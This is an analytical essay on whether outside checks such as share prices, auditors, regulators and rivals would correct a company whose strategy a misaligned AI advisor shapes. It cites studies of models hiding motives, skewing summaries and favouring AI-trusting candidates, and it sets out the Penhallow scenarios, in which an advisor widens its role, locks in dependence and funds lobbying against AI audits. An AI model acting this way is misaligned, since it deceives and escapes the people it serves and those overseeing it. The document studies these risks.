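# Would markets, auditors, regulators and rivals correct a company steered by a misaligned AI advisor?

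## What is an AI-steered corporate strategy, and who outside the company could correct it?

Executives increasingly ask AI systems strategic questions, such as whether to enter a market, buy a rival or close a plant. An AI advisor is a system that executives consult on strategy while keeping the formal decision themselves. A company's strategy is AI-steered when the advisor's recommendations have materially shaped it. Good advice can do this too, but a misaligned advisor pursues aims different from those of the people it should serve. A company that trusted one could use its money, staff and political influence for ends that none of its managers chose.

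The board of directors should be the first to catch an AI-steered strategy, but it may not be well placed to. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) model how boards deal with chief executives who have an AI advisor. They point out that consulting it is private and nearly costless, unlike hiring a bank or a consultancy. Korn Ferry, an executive-search firm that sells advice on the problem, says on its page *Is AI or the CEO Making Decisions?* that directors find it hard to tell whether AI informed a chief executive's decision or in effect made it. If the board misses the problem, correction has to come from an outside check, meaning any person or institution beyond the company's management and board that can detect a strategy and penalize the company for it.

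### How much executives rely on AI

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives personally used AI for an average of about an hour and a half in a typical working week. Some 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Chief executives used it more than other senior executives did, and average use among the British respondents rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. These hours include drafting emails, so they overstate strategic use, but they leave out any AI that staff used to prepare papers.

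Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) is more directly relevant. In August and September 2025 the institute, the research arm of a consultancy that sells AI services, asked 500 top executives about decisions such as acquisitions, major investments and market entry. It found that 17% used AI actively, meaning as standard practice at several stages of a decision, and another 42% used it selectively. Among the 100 chief executives, the figures were 17% and 37%, and another 41% were still experimenting. The survey counted ordinary forecasting software as AI, which raises these figures. Many respondents were also uneasy about disclosing their use of AI. Of those who preferred not to discuss it publicly, 72% cited the reputational damage if an AI-influenced decision went wrong.

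Attitudes had shifted further by the spring of 2026. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) reported an IBM study in which 64% of chief executives were comfortable making major strategic decisions on AI-generated input. A year earlier, 62% had thought generative AI too risky for core business functions. Being comfortable with such decisions doesn't mean executives were making them, but asking AI about strategy was already common by then, even if few executives spent many hours a week on it.

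### How an advisor shapes a decision it does not make

An advisor without a vote can still have a good deal of influence over a decision through the work it does beforehand, such as drawing up the options. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of five recommendations on investments, careers, courses of study and start-ups. AI-related options appeared in 75% of the lists, though only 41% for investment questions, and usually came first when they appeared. These shares are hard to judge because nobody knows what the right share would be. The researchers found stronger evidence of bias when they changed a job's title to an AI-related one and left every other detail alone, which raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%.

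AI advice on strategy itself has a similar slant. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) found that, whatever the company's situation, models mostly favoured the same fashionable choices, such as differentiation over commoditisation and the long term over the short term.

Summaries matter at least as much, since few chief executives read a 200-page file. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model summarize management's discussion of results in quarterly filings by S&P 100 companies. They then asked other models whether the text supported an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic view of the company. The view changed in 31.5% of cases when the reader saw the summary instead of the original, compared with 7% when it reread the original. The summaries kept the headline results but dropped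 many of the caveats and comparisons, which fell from 25% of the facts in the source to 9% in the summary. A summary could therefore mislead without saying anything false. Because the readers were models, the exact rates may not hold for people.

Leaving things out is also the easiest way for an advisor with its own aim to persuade. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about politicians and their AI advisors, suggests that persuasion often requires no explicit lies, only highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. The essay argues for this only briefly, but the claim fits what Lee and colleagues measured in a setting where no one was trying to mislead anyone.

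AI advice can change people's decisions. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants who reported medical training or experience answered exam questions, read an AI analysis and could then revise their answers. They changed 27.6% of them, mostly for the better. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and only 2.8% of answers went from right to wrong. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports a worse result for business forecasting. Nearly 300 managers and executives were asked to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and improved their forecasts.

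### Evidence that models pursue unintended aims

A model could show any of these slants without having a motive. If it was trained on a lot of enthusiastic writing about AI, it may just reproduce the enthusiasm. Two studies from 2026 come closer to showing models serving an interest that their users didn't ask them to.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that their estimate was biased. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Many of the effects were small, and the researchers did not test real high-stakes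 tasks. They found the bias by running the same question many times with one detail changed. A chief executive who asks only once gets one plausible number and has nothing to compare it with, so the bias would be hard to notice.

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on how much to spend on research and marketing. Cutting the spending would raise short-term operating income, and the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if that income reached a target. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 percentage points deeper when the forecast fell just short of the target than when it cleared it. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the gap was 4.3 points. The difference suggests loyalty to the boss, but the evidence is statistically weak (p = 0.065). A follow-up with four of the models found a clearer gap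 between cases where the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and cases where it went to another executive.

In one trial that So and Imas reproduce, the model concluded in its reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus, then sent the chief executive a rationale that didn't mention the bonus. Most of the eight models were small or old, and three showed no significant response to the bonus. The bias also favoured the person asking at the company's expense, so an advisor can be misaligned with shareholders and still suit the chief executive.

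Other results are milder. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) gave models a payoff that conflicted with the user's. The models still passed on nearly everything they knew, but exaggerated by a steady amount in the direction of their payoff. A user who knew the size of the exaggeration could subtract it. Deliberately installed aims are more dangerous. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial decisions.

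There is no known case of an AI advisor deliberately steering a real company towards its own aims, but companies consult these advisors privately, so cases could have gone unnoticed. Without known cases, most evidence about the outside checks has to come from human fraud, error and bad judgement. Some of that evidence should apply well to AI advisors, because shareholders lose money on a bad acquisition whoever proposed it. Evidence about how people catch liars probably applies poorly. A crooked executive often leaves a money trail and accomplices who may talk, whereas an executive who follows a misaligned advisor may sincerely believe in the plan.

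### The outside checks

Shareholders own the company and elect its directors. They can vote against directors or sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes new capital more expensive and a takeover cheaper. An activist investor buys a stake to press for changes in management or strategy. Market discipline refers to all these pressures and the loss of customers to rivals.

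Short sellers borrow shares, sell them, and profit if the price falls before they buy them back. This gives them a reason to look for bad news that shareholders may prefer not to find.

Auditors are accountants who check whether a company's financial statements are fair and free of material error. Analysts, many of them at banks and brokers, forecast profits and recommend shares to investors. Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. All three groups see many companies and ask each one a fairly narrow set of questions.

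Regulators enforce particular laws, such as those on securities, competition or product safety, and can often demand documents that investors never see. Courts can order a company to produce records, pay damages or stop what it is doing, but only after someone brings a case.

If the strategy raises the company's costs or makes its products worse, competitors take its customers, even if they don't understand the strategy. This works less well when rivals make the same mistake at the same time, which is a real possibility if they all consult models with the uniform preferences that Romasanta and colleagues describe.

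### Four conditions for correcting a strategy

To correct a strategy, a check must meet four conditions:

1. It must see the strategy.
2. It must have a reason to object.
3. It must have the power to change the strategy.
4. It must act before the damage is lasting.

Outsiders can judge a company's strategy without knowing about the advisor behind it. A shareholder, for example, can oppose an overpriced acquisition without knowing who proposed it. But outsiders also need a reason to object, which is easier to overlook. Shareholders mostly care about returns, auditors about misstatements, and competition regulators about competition, so they may not object to a strategy that harms someone else, even when they can see it.

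No single institution has to meet all four conditions. A short seller might expose something that a regulator then stops. But each handover takes time, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet. And if the company drops a bad plan under pressure but keeps the advisor, its next plan will come from the same system.

### Three strategies at an invented company

Penhallow is a fictional listed company that makes pumps and compressors for factories. Its chief executive consults an AI advisor every day, has had good results from its advice, and presents most of its recommendations to the board as her own. Suppose the advisor is misaligned and aims to widen its own role and avoid scrutiny.

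In strategy A, Penhallow pays $1.2 billion for a factory-monitoring software company, far more than the business could plausibly earn back. The advisor listed the possible targets and summarised each one, and after the deal, data from every Penhallow plant will run through the advisor. The purchase is public and expensive, so shareholders can see it and have a reason to object. But they would struggle to distinguish it from an ordinary bad acquisition, or from the general lean towards AI that Trabelsi and colleagues measured.

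In strategy B, Penhallow moves its purchasing, hiring and records onto systems that only the advisor can run. Costs fall and profits rise. Within a few years the employees who knew the old systems have left, and going back would be slow and expensive.

The hiring element could make strategy B harder to reverse. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different attitudes to AI. All seven marked down candidates who stressed verification and human oversight. In a second simulation, boards of AI-trusting directors approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, compared with 14.9% for boards of sceptics. The directors were models instructed to be trusting or sceptical, so the instructions account for some of the gap. If real hiring worked even partly this way, Penhallow would slowly lose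 the people most likely to complain.

In strategy C, Penhallow helps fund a campaign against a proposed rule that would require independent audits of AI systems. It gives the money through a trade association, and the sum is trivial compared with its profits. In its memo, the advisor describes the rule as a compliance burden, which it may well be. If the campaign succeeds, most of the harm from unaudited systems falls on people outside Penhallow. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a company imposes on others and does not bear itself. A shareholder who found out about the donation might approve of it.

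## Why might outside institutions be expected to restrain an AI advisor?

People often rely on agents who know more than they do, such as fund managers and chief executives. Some of these agents cheat, but most clients still come out ahead, partly because courts and rivals punish the worst abuses. People who expect outsiders to restrain a misaligned AI advisor assume that the same arrangements will work on AI. AI researchers and economists have argued about that assumption since 2019, mostly in essays and online comments, and usually about systems far more capable than the one Penhallow uses.

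### Companies that chase what they can measure

The argument began with *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He first observes that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. For instance, it can find ways to persuade a voter, but it is much less useful for helping the voter work out whom to support. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of possible actions.

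Profit is a measurable stand-in for the value a company delivers to its customers. In Christiano's scenario, it slowly becomes a worse measure of that value, until companies make most of their money by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use their wealth to affect the world, their advisors manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

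In this scenario, outside checks work for a while. People notice problems, improve the measures and ban particular abuses. Eventually oversight becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that, like the advisor, learn by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really are getting richer and the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

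The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because that is how it gets put to use. At first it would be helpful and look harmless, and it might make reasonable policy recommendations so that more people consulted it. Christiano calls attempts to suppress these AIs "immune systems", and argues that they work only while the people or programs running them understand more than the AI they are trying to catch. He adds that institutions good at stopping small failures may never see the medium-sized failure that would lead them to adopt stronger precautions.

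Christiano's essay offers a scenario without data, and he didn't think that scenario was the most likely future. In the comments, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought a weaker AI could spot most attempts to tamper with the evidence people rely on, because a system would usually leave hints before it succeeded. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late, which suggests it could still catch an advisor with today's abilities.

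### Why economists expect modest losses

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) that Christiano's fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency. In that literature, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't. An agency rent is the extra gain the agent keeps because the principal can't fully observe what the agent knows and does.

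An example shows where the rent comes from. Suppose Penhallow hires a saleswoman to sell an old factory. Hard work would raise the chance of a good price from 50% to 80%, but the effort would cost her the equivalent of $30,000. If Penhallow could watch her work, it could pay her $30,000 to work hard. But it can see only the final price, so it offers a bonus for a good one. It cannot fine her for a bad one. Since hard work raises her chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, the bonus must be at least $100,000 to make the effort worthwhile. With an 80% chance of getting it, she earns $80,000 on average. Subtracting the $30,000 cost of her effort leaves a rent of $50,000.

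In general, the rent in this model is the cost of effort multiplied by the chance of success without effort, divided by how much effort raises that chance. The rent doesn't depend on the saleswoman's intelligence. The model already assumes she is perfectly rational, and Penhallow still doesn't need to pay her more than $80,000 on average.

Hanson's main point is that economists' models usually assume agents reason perfectly, yet still tend to produce limited rents. He finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the work. If agents help people do twice as much, both the gains and the losses to rents double, and people are still better off. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to outgrow the gains until people would have been better off without the help.

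Hanson also asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing cleverer agents, and suspects the child would do better. Anyone who believes AI is a special case should therefore have to show why.

He lists conditions that make agency harder, and several fit an AI advisor rather well. Agency is harder when the agent's information and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, and an executive usually consults an AI advisor in private. It is harder when results are noisy, and it can take years to tell whether an acquisition was a mistake. It is also harder when agents can coordinate easily, which may be true of copies of one model advising many companies. But agents have less bargaining power when they are easy to replace, and a company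 can usually switch to a competing model in an afternoon, unless it has rebuilt its operations around the first one.

Experiments on AI agency problems have been modest so far. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The study shows that such conflicts can arise, even with old models, but it provides little evidence of how large the losses would be in corporate strategy.

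### What the models leave out

Suppose the saleswoman has an option Penhallow hasn't thought of. She can secretly promise the buyer ten years of cheap pumps in return for a good price on the factory. She would then collect her bonus with almost no effort, and Penhallow would lose millions. The original calculation left this out because it included only two choices, working hard or not.

Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude harmful actions the principal didn't foresee. A more capable agent will probably have more options that its principal hasn't considered. The models can be used to calculate the effects of those options only after someone has listed them.

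Principal-agent models rarely feature an agent who is cleverer than the principal. Hanson is right that economists often assume perfectly rational agents, but they usually assume perfectly rational principals too. His example of a twelve-year-old is closer to the AI case than most of the models he relies on. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its results a great deal, so the literature has no general answer to how large an AI advisor's rents would be.

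There is a reasonable defence of Hanson. Real principals have always been unaware of some of what their agents could do. Patients, for example, don't know every way a surgeon could cheat them. If this had caused large losses that the standard models couldn't explain, economists would have had good reason to build better models. But the defence depends on AI advisors surprising people about as often and as badly as human agents do.

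The standard models also assume that a court will enforce whatever contract the two sides sign, and this assumption matters more for the outside checks. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on institutions or rivals that punish agents who go too far. History has many examples of what can happen without them. Edward V became king of England at the age of twelve in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III. In 1629 the chief minister of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king, who had reigned for 36 days.

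These cases establish that economists have mostly studied settings where someone could punish a disloyal agent, and that agents have sometimes taken everything when nobody could punish them. They don't prove that clever advisors are especially dangerous to weak principals, because ambitious subordinates overthrew adults too. For example, the Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest when he was in his twenties. To test the idea, a historian would have to compare how often child and adult rulers lost power.

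Penhallow is much closer to the first kind of setting. It has competitors and operates under working courts and securities laws. But courts cannot fine or imprison its advisor. They can punish only the company and its executives, who may have followed the advice in good faith. The threat of punishment can still make executives more careful about which advice they accept, and they can replace an advisor that gets them into trouble. The threat won't deter the advisor unless the advisor has some reason to care about being replaced.

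If the abuse were obvious, people would probably soon stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. But they may not notice the abuse if each recommendation looks sensible.

### Small rents that add up

Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. An AI advisor draws no salary, so its rent would more likely take the form of data, computing power or a larger role in decisions. In strategy A, the software acquisition, Penhallow's advisor gains access to data from every plant. That might do the company little harm in any one year, but it would also make the advisor harder to do without and give it more influence over the next decision. Agency models measure how much an agent can extract, but they generally don't cover what it then does with the gains.

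Rents also measure only the principal's losses. Strategy C, the campaign against independent audits of AI systems, mostly harms people outside Penhallow, so an agency model with shareholders as the principal would show almost no failure. Even if Hanson is right that agency losses stay modest, his argument doesn't cover those harms.

### Would shareholders tolerate a company that harmed them?

Suppose Penhallow's directors go further and replace the chief executive with an AI system. At first it meets the board before every major decision. Rivals that hold fewer meetings move faster, so the directors agree to hold fewer too. The system warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they accept this because their rivals are doing the same. All the boards would prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to go first, and competition law makes it risky for them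 to agree to slow down together. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with each other, and nobody can tell whether they still serve their owners.

The obvious objection is that shareholders have every reason to stop a company from piling up resources without ever passing them the benefits, because such a company is failing at its most basic task. An automated chief executive that served the shareholders would tell the board where the company was heading. If it kept the directors happy from meeting to meeting while drifting away from what they wanted, it would already be misaligned, and the best remedy would be to fix the system. On this view, competition matters mainly because it tempts boards to trust systems that don't deserve it.

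How much competition matters depends on how much oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owners reinvest. If one owner reinvests 95% while everybody else reinvests 99%, she will still have about 69% of her original share of total wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If human oversight slowed companies that little, they could keep it for a very long time. But it would slow them far more if a careful board needed a week for decisions that a rival's system made in seconds. Nobody has measured this for AI-run companies, because hardly any exist.

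*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could lead people to lose control of the economy even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, and people's influence would shrink as the economy came to need them less. Companies could then use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make it easier for them to automate more and grow richer still. In this way, they could gradually weaken the outside institutions that are supposed to restrain them.

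Critics answered that shareholders and directors would have AI advisors of their own, and could ask them whether a change in how the company was run would cost them their power. If so, they could vote against it out of self-interest, without any broad agreement between companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that even if human labour became worthless, people would still own the capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. The essay accepts that a small number of owners might end up with the wealth and power, but doubts that those owners would also lose control, since truthful AI assistants would warn them in time.

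The same essay points out that handing decisions to a trustworthy and more competent AI could be a very good idea. This complicates outside checks, because heavy reliance on an advisor isn't evidence that anything is wrong, and investors might sensibly reward it.

In a similar exchange under Christiano's essay in 2019, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a world of half-trustworthy AI wouldn't last, because people with fairly well-aligned systems would use them at once to build better ones and to undo the kind of manipulation social media companies practise when they maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly everything else. Applied to a company, his argument suggests that the timing of the first serious challenge matters a great deal.

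All these replies depend on people asking for advice, getting an honest answer and acting on it, which often doesn't happen. Hugo Chávez could have asked almost any economist about price controls in Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. Chief executives also answer to the institutions they run, and one who asked for a slower, safer course might soon lose the job. Many shareholders hold hundreds of companies through index funds and know very little about what any of them is doing. This has done them little harm so far, because companies have mostly made money for their owners without close supervision.

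*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to give the best version of the view it rejects, in which people gradually stop wanting the truth. They prefer AI systems that play down long-term risks, because such systems flatter them and justify what they are already doing. A minority still pays for truthful AI, but everybody else denies that those systems are any more truthful. The essay describes this version as more convincing than expected. It still rates everyone losing control, even with well-aligned AI, as much less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among people.

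The critics' reassurance therefore works best when the AI is aligned, a condition that a company with a misaligned advisor doesn't meet. Shareholders could still be safe if their own advisors were different and more honest. There is a little evidence for this, because the bias that Betley and colleagues found differed between suppliers. A second opinion from another supplier might expose that kind of slant, but it would be less likely to expose one that the suppliers share, such as the general enthusiasm for AI.

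### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how institutions behave, and evidence from human misconduct and error can test a good deal of it. Part of it is whether outside checks meet the four conditions for correcting a strategy. Hanson's optimism needs them to do so fairly often, even when every step of the strategy looked reasonable. The rest comes down to three claims:

1. Careful companies can survive against careless ones. If human review is cheap, competition will punish bad advice. If it is expensive, competition will punish the companies that check.
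2. The AI tools that investors, auditors and regulators use are honest enough, and different enough from the company's advisor, to catch its mistakes.
3. Companies face quicker and harsher correction than governments do. Sceptics of AI risk tend to assume this when they set aside the deposed kings, and it could be true of losses to shareholders while being false of harm to everyone else.

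## How quickly does a share price reveal a harmful strategy?

A company's share price is roughly what investors think its future payments to shareholders are worth today. If investors believe a strategy will waste money, they pay less for the shares, even while the company reports healthy profits. In principle, this makes the share price the fastest outside check, because it can fall years before any loss appears in the accounts.

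### How a low price puts pressure on managers

Many chief executives receive much of their pay in shares. If Penhallow's chief executive holds $20 million of its shares, a 5% fall in their price costs her $1 million. That gives her a reason to avoid strategies investors dislike, unless she expects the price to recover before she sells.

A low share price also makes raising money more expensive. At $40 a share, Penhallow would have to issue 10 million new shares to raise $400 million. At $20 it would have to issue 20 million, and the existing shareholders would give up a much larger part of the company. But a company that funds its plans from its own earnings can ignore this for years.

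The most drastic pressure is a takeover. According to a theory from the 1960s, bad management lowers the share price until rival managers see a bargain. They then buy enough shares to take control and hope to profit by running the company better, as Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* explains. If they have to offer 30% above the market price to get those shares, they must expect to make the company worth at least 30% more than its current price, so a strategy that destroys 5% of its value won't attract them. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the research on mergers, concludes that hostile takeovers do nothing meaningful to discipline underperforming managers, although scholars of corporate law rely heavily on the idea that they do.

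### Announced decisions and hidden losses

These pressures work only if the price reflects the harm, and that depends on how investors learn about it. Suppose the stock market values Penhallow at $8 billion, and investors think the software company in strategy A is worth $800 million to Penhallow. Penhallow is paying $1.2 billion for it, so it is wasting $400 million, or 5% of its own value. Investors who understand this can mark the shares down by 5% on the day of the announcement, without waiting for the loss to happen.

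Now suppose the advisor instead costs shareholders 2% a year through hundreds of small decisions that nobody outside the company sees. Investors would have to infer the harm from disappointing returns. But Penhallow's shares move by much more than 2% when steel prices change or a big customer cancels an order.

A short calculation shows how long the harm could stay hidden. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that movements of the market or of similar shares don't explain. Call its yearly standard deviation *s* and the yearly loss from the strategy *d*. After *T* years, the average abnormal return has a standard error of *s*/√*T*. Dividing the loss by this standard error gives the t-statistic, *d*√*T*/*s*, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they stop blaming chance. Setting it equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives:

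*T* = (2*s*/*d*)²

The table assumes that *s* is 25% for a single company, a round number chosen for illustration. Steadier companies would have a lower *s*.

| Yearly loss | One company (*s* = 25%) | One company measured against very similar rivals (*s* = 10%) | Average of 100 unrelated companies (*s* = 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 625 years | 100 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 100 years | 16 years | 1 year |
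| 10% | 25 years | 4 years | 3 months |

An announced loss is far easier to see than a gradual one. A year has about 252 trading days, so a yearly volatility of 25% corresponds to about 1.6% a day. A 5% fall on the day of an announcement is about three daily standard deviations. If the same loss is spread over a year, it is only a fifth of the yearly standard deviation.

The formula assumes that the loss and the volatility stay constant and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. It also assumes that investors know exactly what the shares would have returned without the strategy. They never do, so the real times would be longer. Even after *T* years, the t-statistic has only a 50% chance of having reached 2. For an 80% chance, investors would have to wait about twice as long. Checking the price every day instead of every year doesn't help, because the precision of an average return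 depends on how long the record is.

The loss must also surprise investors every year. When they come to expect it to continue, they mark the price down once, and returns then go back to normal.

Screening share prices would also produce false alarms. Among 4,000 listed companies, about 90 would have a t-statistic below −2 by chance alone.

Investors have better information than this. They can compare Penhallow with other pump makers, which removes the effect of steel prices, and they can study the profits of each division. A leaked memo could reveal the strategy within a day. Investors can also act on weaker evidence, since reaching a t-statistic of 1 takes a quarter of the time needed to reach 2.

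Pooling returns across companies would help most with a misaligned AI advisor. If 100 companies followed the same harmful advice and their returns were otherwise unrelated, a 2% loss would show up in their average return in about six years. This might make an AI advisor easier to catch than a human executive, since no executive runs 100 companies. But investors would need to know which companies had used the advisor, and many of the executives in Capgemini's survey were uneasy about disclosing that.

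### How well prices react to news

There is strong evidence that share prices react quickly to clear news. On the day the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by almost 12%, while those of the other main contractors fell by 2% or 3% (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003). There was no official finding on the cause until more than four months later, when a presidential commission blamed a seal in one of the boosters.

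Broader studies also find that much of the movement in prices reflects real information. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Information, Trading, and Volatility*, used text analysis to identify news relevant to a company's value, which accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, attributed 37% of the variance of returns to public news about the company, 24% to private information that traders reveal by buying and selling, 8% to information about the whole market, and the remaining 31% to noise.

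These results suggest that the market can judge an announced decision, but they give little reason to expect it to detect a slow loss, because real news about pump orders hides a 2% drag as well as noise does.

### What acquisitions show

Acquisitions are a good test because companies announce them on a particular day and usually state the price. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, added up how much the shareholders of American acquirers gained or lost around announcements. From 1998 to 2001 they lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in all of the 1980s. Without the 87 deals that each lost the acquirer's shareholders at least $1 billion, shareholders would have gained overall from 1998 to 2001.

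The companies behind those 87 deals mostly had very high share prices beforehand, and they performed poorly afterwards. So investors seem to have recognised some terrible deals immediately. But they had also driven up the price of the shares that the companies could use to pay for those deals, and the threat of a fall in that price didn't stop managers from going ahead.

It is less clear that the market can rank ordinary deals. *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2020) compared abnormal returns around announcements with measures of how the acquisitions later turned out, and found no correlation. A simple model using standard facts available on the day of the announcement predicted the outcomes reasonably well, but the announcement returns didn't reflect even those predictions. In a later summary, Ben-David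 notes that more than 92% of merger studies in the top journals use these returns to measure the quality of a deal.

Ben-David and his co-authors favour the explanation that investors also learn about the acquirer itself from an announcement. If Penhallow buys a software company, investors may conclude that its managers see little growth left in pumps. The shares could then fall by 5% even if the deal is good. This weakens the reassuring half of the calculation above. A fall of three standard deviations shows that investors learned something, but not that they disliked the acquisition, and a price that barely moves doesn't show that they approved of it.

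Share prices may reveal disasters well and everything else badly, which would fit both studies. In that case strategy A, at 5% of Penhallow's value, is probably too small for the share price to reveal reliably.

### Why a wrong price can last

The usual reason for trusting prices is that somebody can make money by correcting a wrong one. Economists have argued about this for decades.

In *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, Summers (1986) asked whether researchers would notice if the market were badly wrong. He imagined valuation errors that were typically close to 30% and shrank by 2% a month, so that half of an error disappeared in about three years. With such errors, high returns tend to be followed by slightly lower ones. But the expected correlation between one month's return and the next is only −0.008, while the standard error with 50 years of monthly data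 is 0.042. Researchers would need just over 5,000 years of data for an even chance of detecting the errors.

Traders have the same difficulty. According to Summers's figures, a trader who knew the market's true value and bought when it was underpriced by a typical amount would earn an extra 0.56% on average over the next month, while the standard deviation of monthly returns is about 6%.

Summers showed that the usual tests couldn't rule out errors of this size, but he didn't show that such errors exist. He also accepted that prices respond to news almost at once, but a price can react correctly to every announcement and still be 30% too high.

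Black (1986), in *Noise*, suggested a looser standard in the same issue of the *Journal of Finance*. He would call a market efficient if the price is more than half the true value and less than twice it, and he thought almost all markets met this standard at least 90% of the time. He admitted that the factor of two was arbitrary. By his definition, a market that prices Penhallow at $8 billion could be efficient even if the company were really worth $5 billion or $15 billion. Strategy A's $400 million overpayment is much smaller than either of those pricing errors.

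In Black's account, many people trade on hunches and stale rumours as if they were information. Better-informed traders bet against them, but keep their bets small because they can never be sure the price doesn't already reflect what they know. The further the price moves from the share's value, the harder they push it back. This suggests that the market corrects large errors more reliably than small ones.

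Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explain why informed traders may fail to correct an overpriced share. Most of them manage other people's money. Suppose a fund borrows Penhallow shares and sells them at $40, convinced that they are worth $32. If the price first rises to $50, the fund has lost $10 a share, even though the bet is now better than when it started. Its clients can't easily tell whether the manager is unlucky or incompetent, so they may withdraw their money and force the fund to buy the shares back at a loss, which pushes the price up further. A manager who foresees this will make a smaller bet.

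Shleifer and Vishny give a real example in the opposite direction. In 1990 and 1991, many funds bought shares of American commercial banks because the shares looked cheap. Prices kept falling, the funds lost most of the money they managed, and many had closed by the time bank shares recovered.

Risk specific to one company matters most because a specialist fund can't easily hedge it. A trader who bets against a pump maker they think is overpriced could lose money if it wins a huge contract next month. Shleifer and Vishny expect some volatile shares to stay overpriced for this reason. Activists and short sellers who publish their findings can speed up the correction, but they face the same risk while they wait.

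### Public information that investors overlook

Sometimes a share price doesn't move even when the evidence is public. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared the wording of American companies' quarterly and annual reports with that of their earlier reports. Most companies reuse their wording, so a change usually means that something has happened. Companies that changed their wording had worse returns afterwards, and the changes also predicted profits, bad news and bankruptcies. Betting against these companies and buying those that made no changes would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, after adjusting for risk.

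Share prices didn't react when the reports came out, which suggests that investors hadn't read them closely. The 22% figure comes from the most profitable version of the strategy, and such patterns tend to weaken once researchers publish them. Software can also now compare two reports in seconds. Even so, companies are legally required to publish these reports, but not an AI advisor's memos to a chief executive.

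Investors are also slow to value things that don't appear on a balance sheet. Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, studied the companies on a well-known American list of the 100 best employers. From 1984 to 2009, their shares returned 3.5% a year more than standard risk factors would predict, and 2.1% more than others in their industries. Edmans measured returns starting the month after each list appeared, to give the market time to react. The pattern was at least as strong after *Fortune* magazine began publishing the list in 1998, and most of the companies were large.

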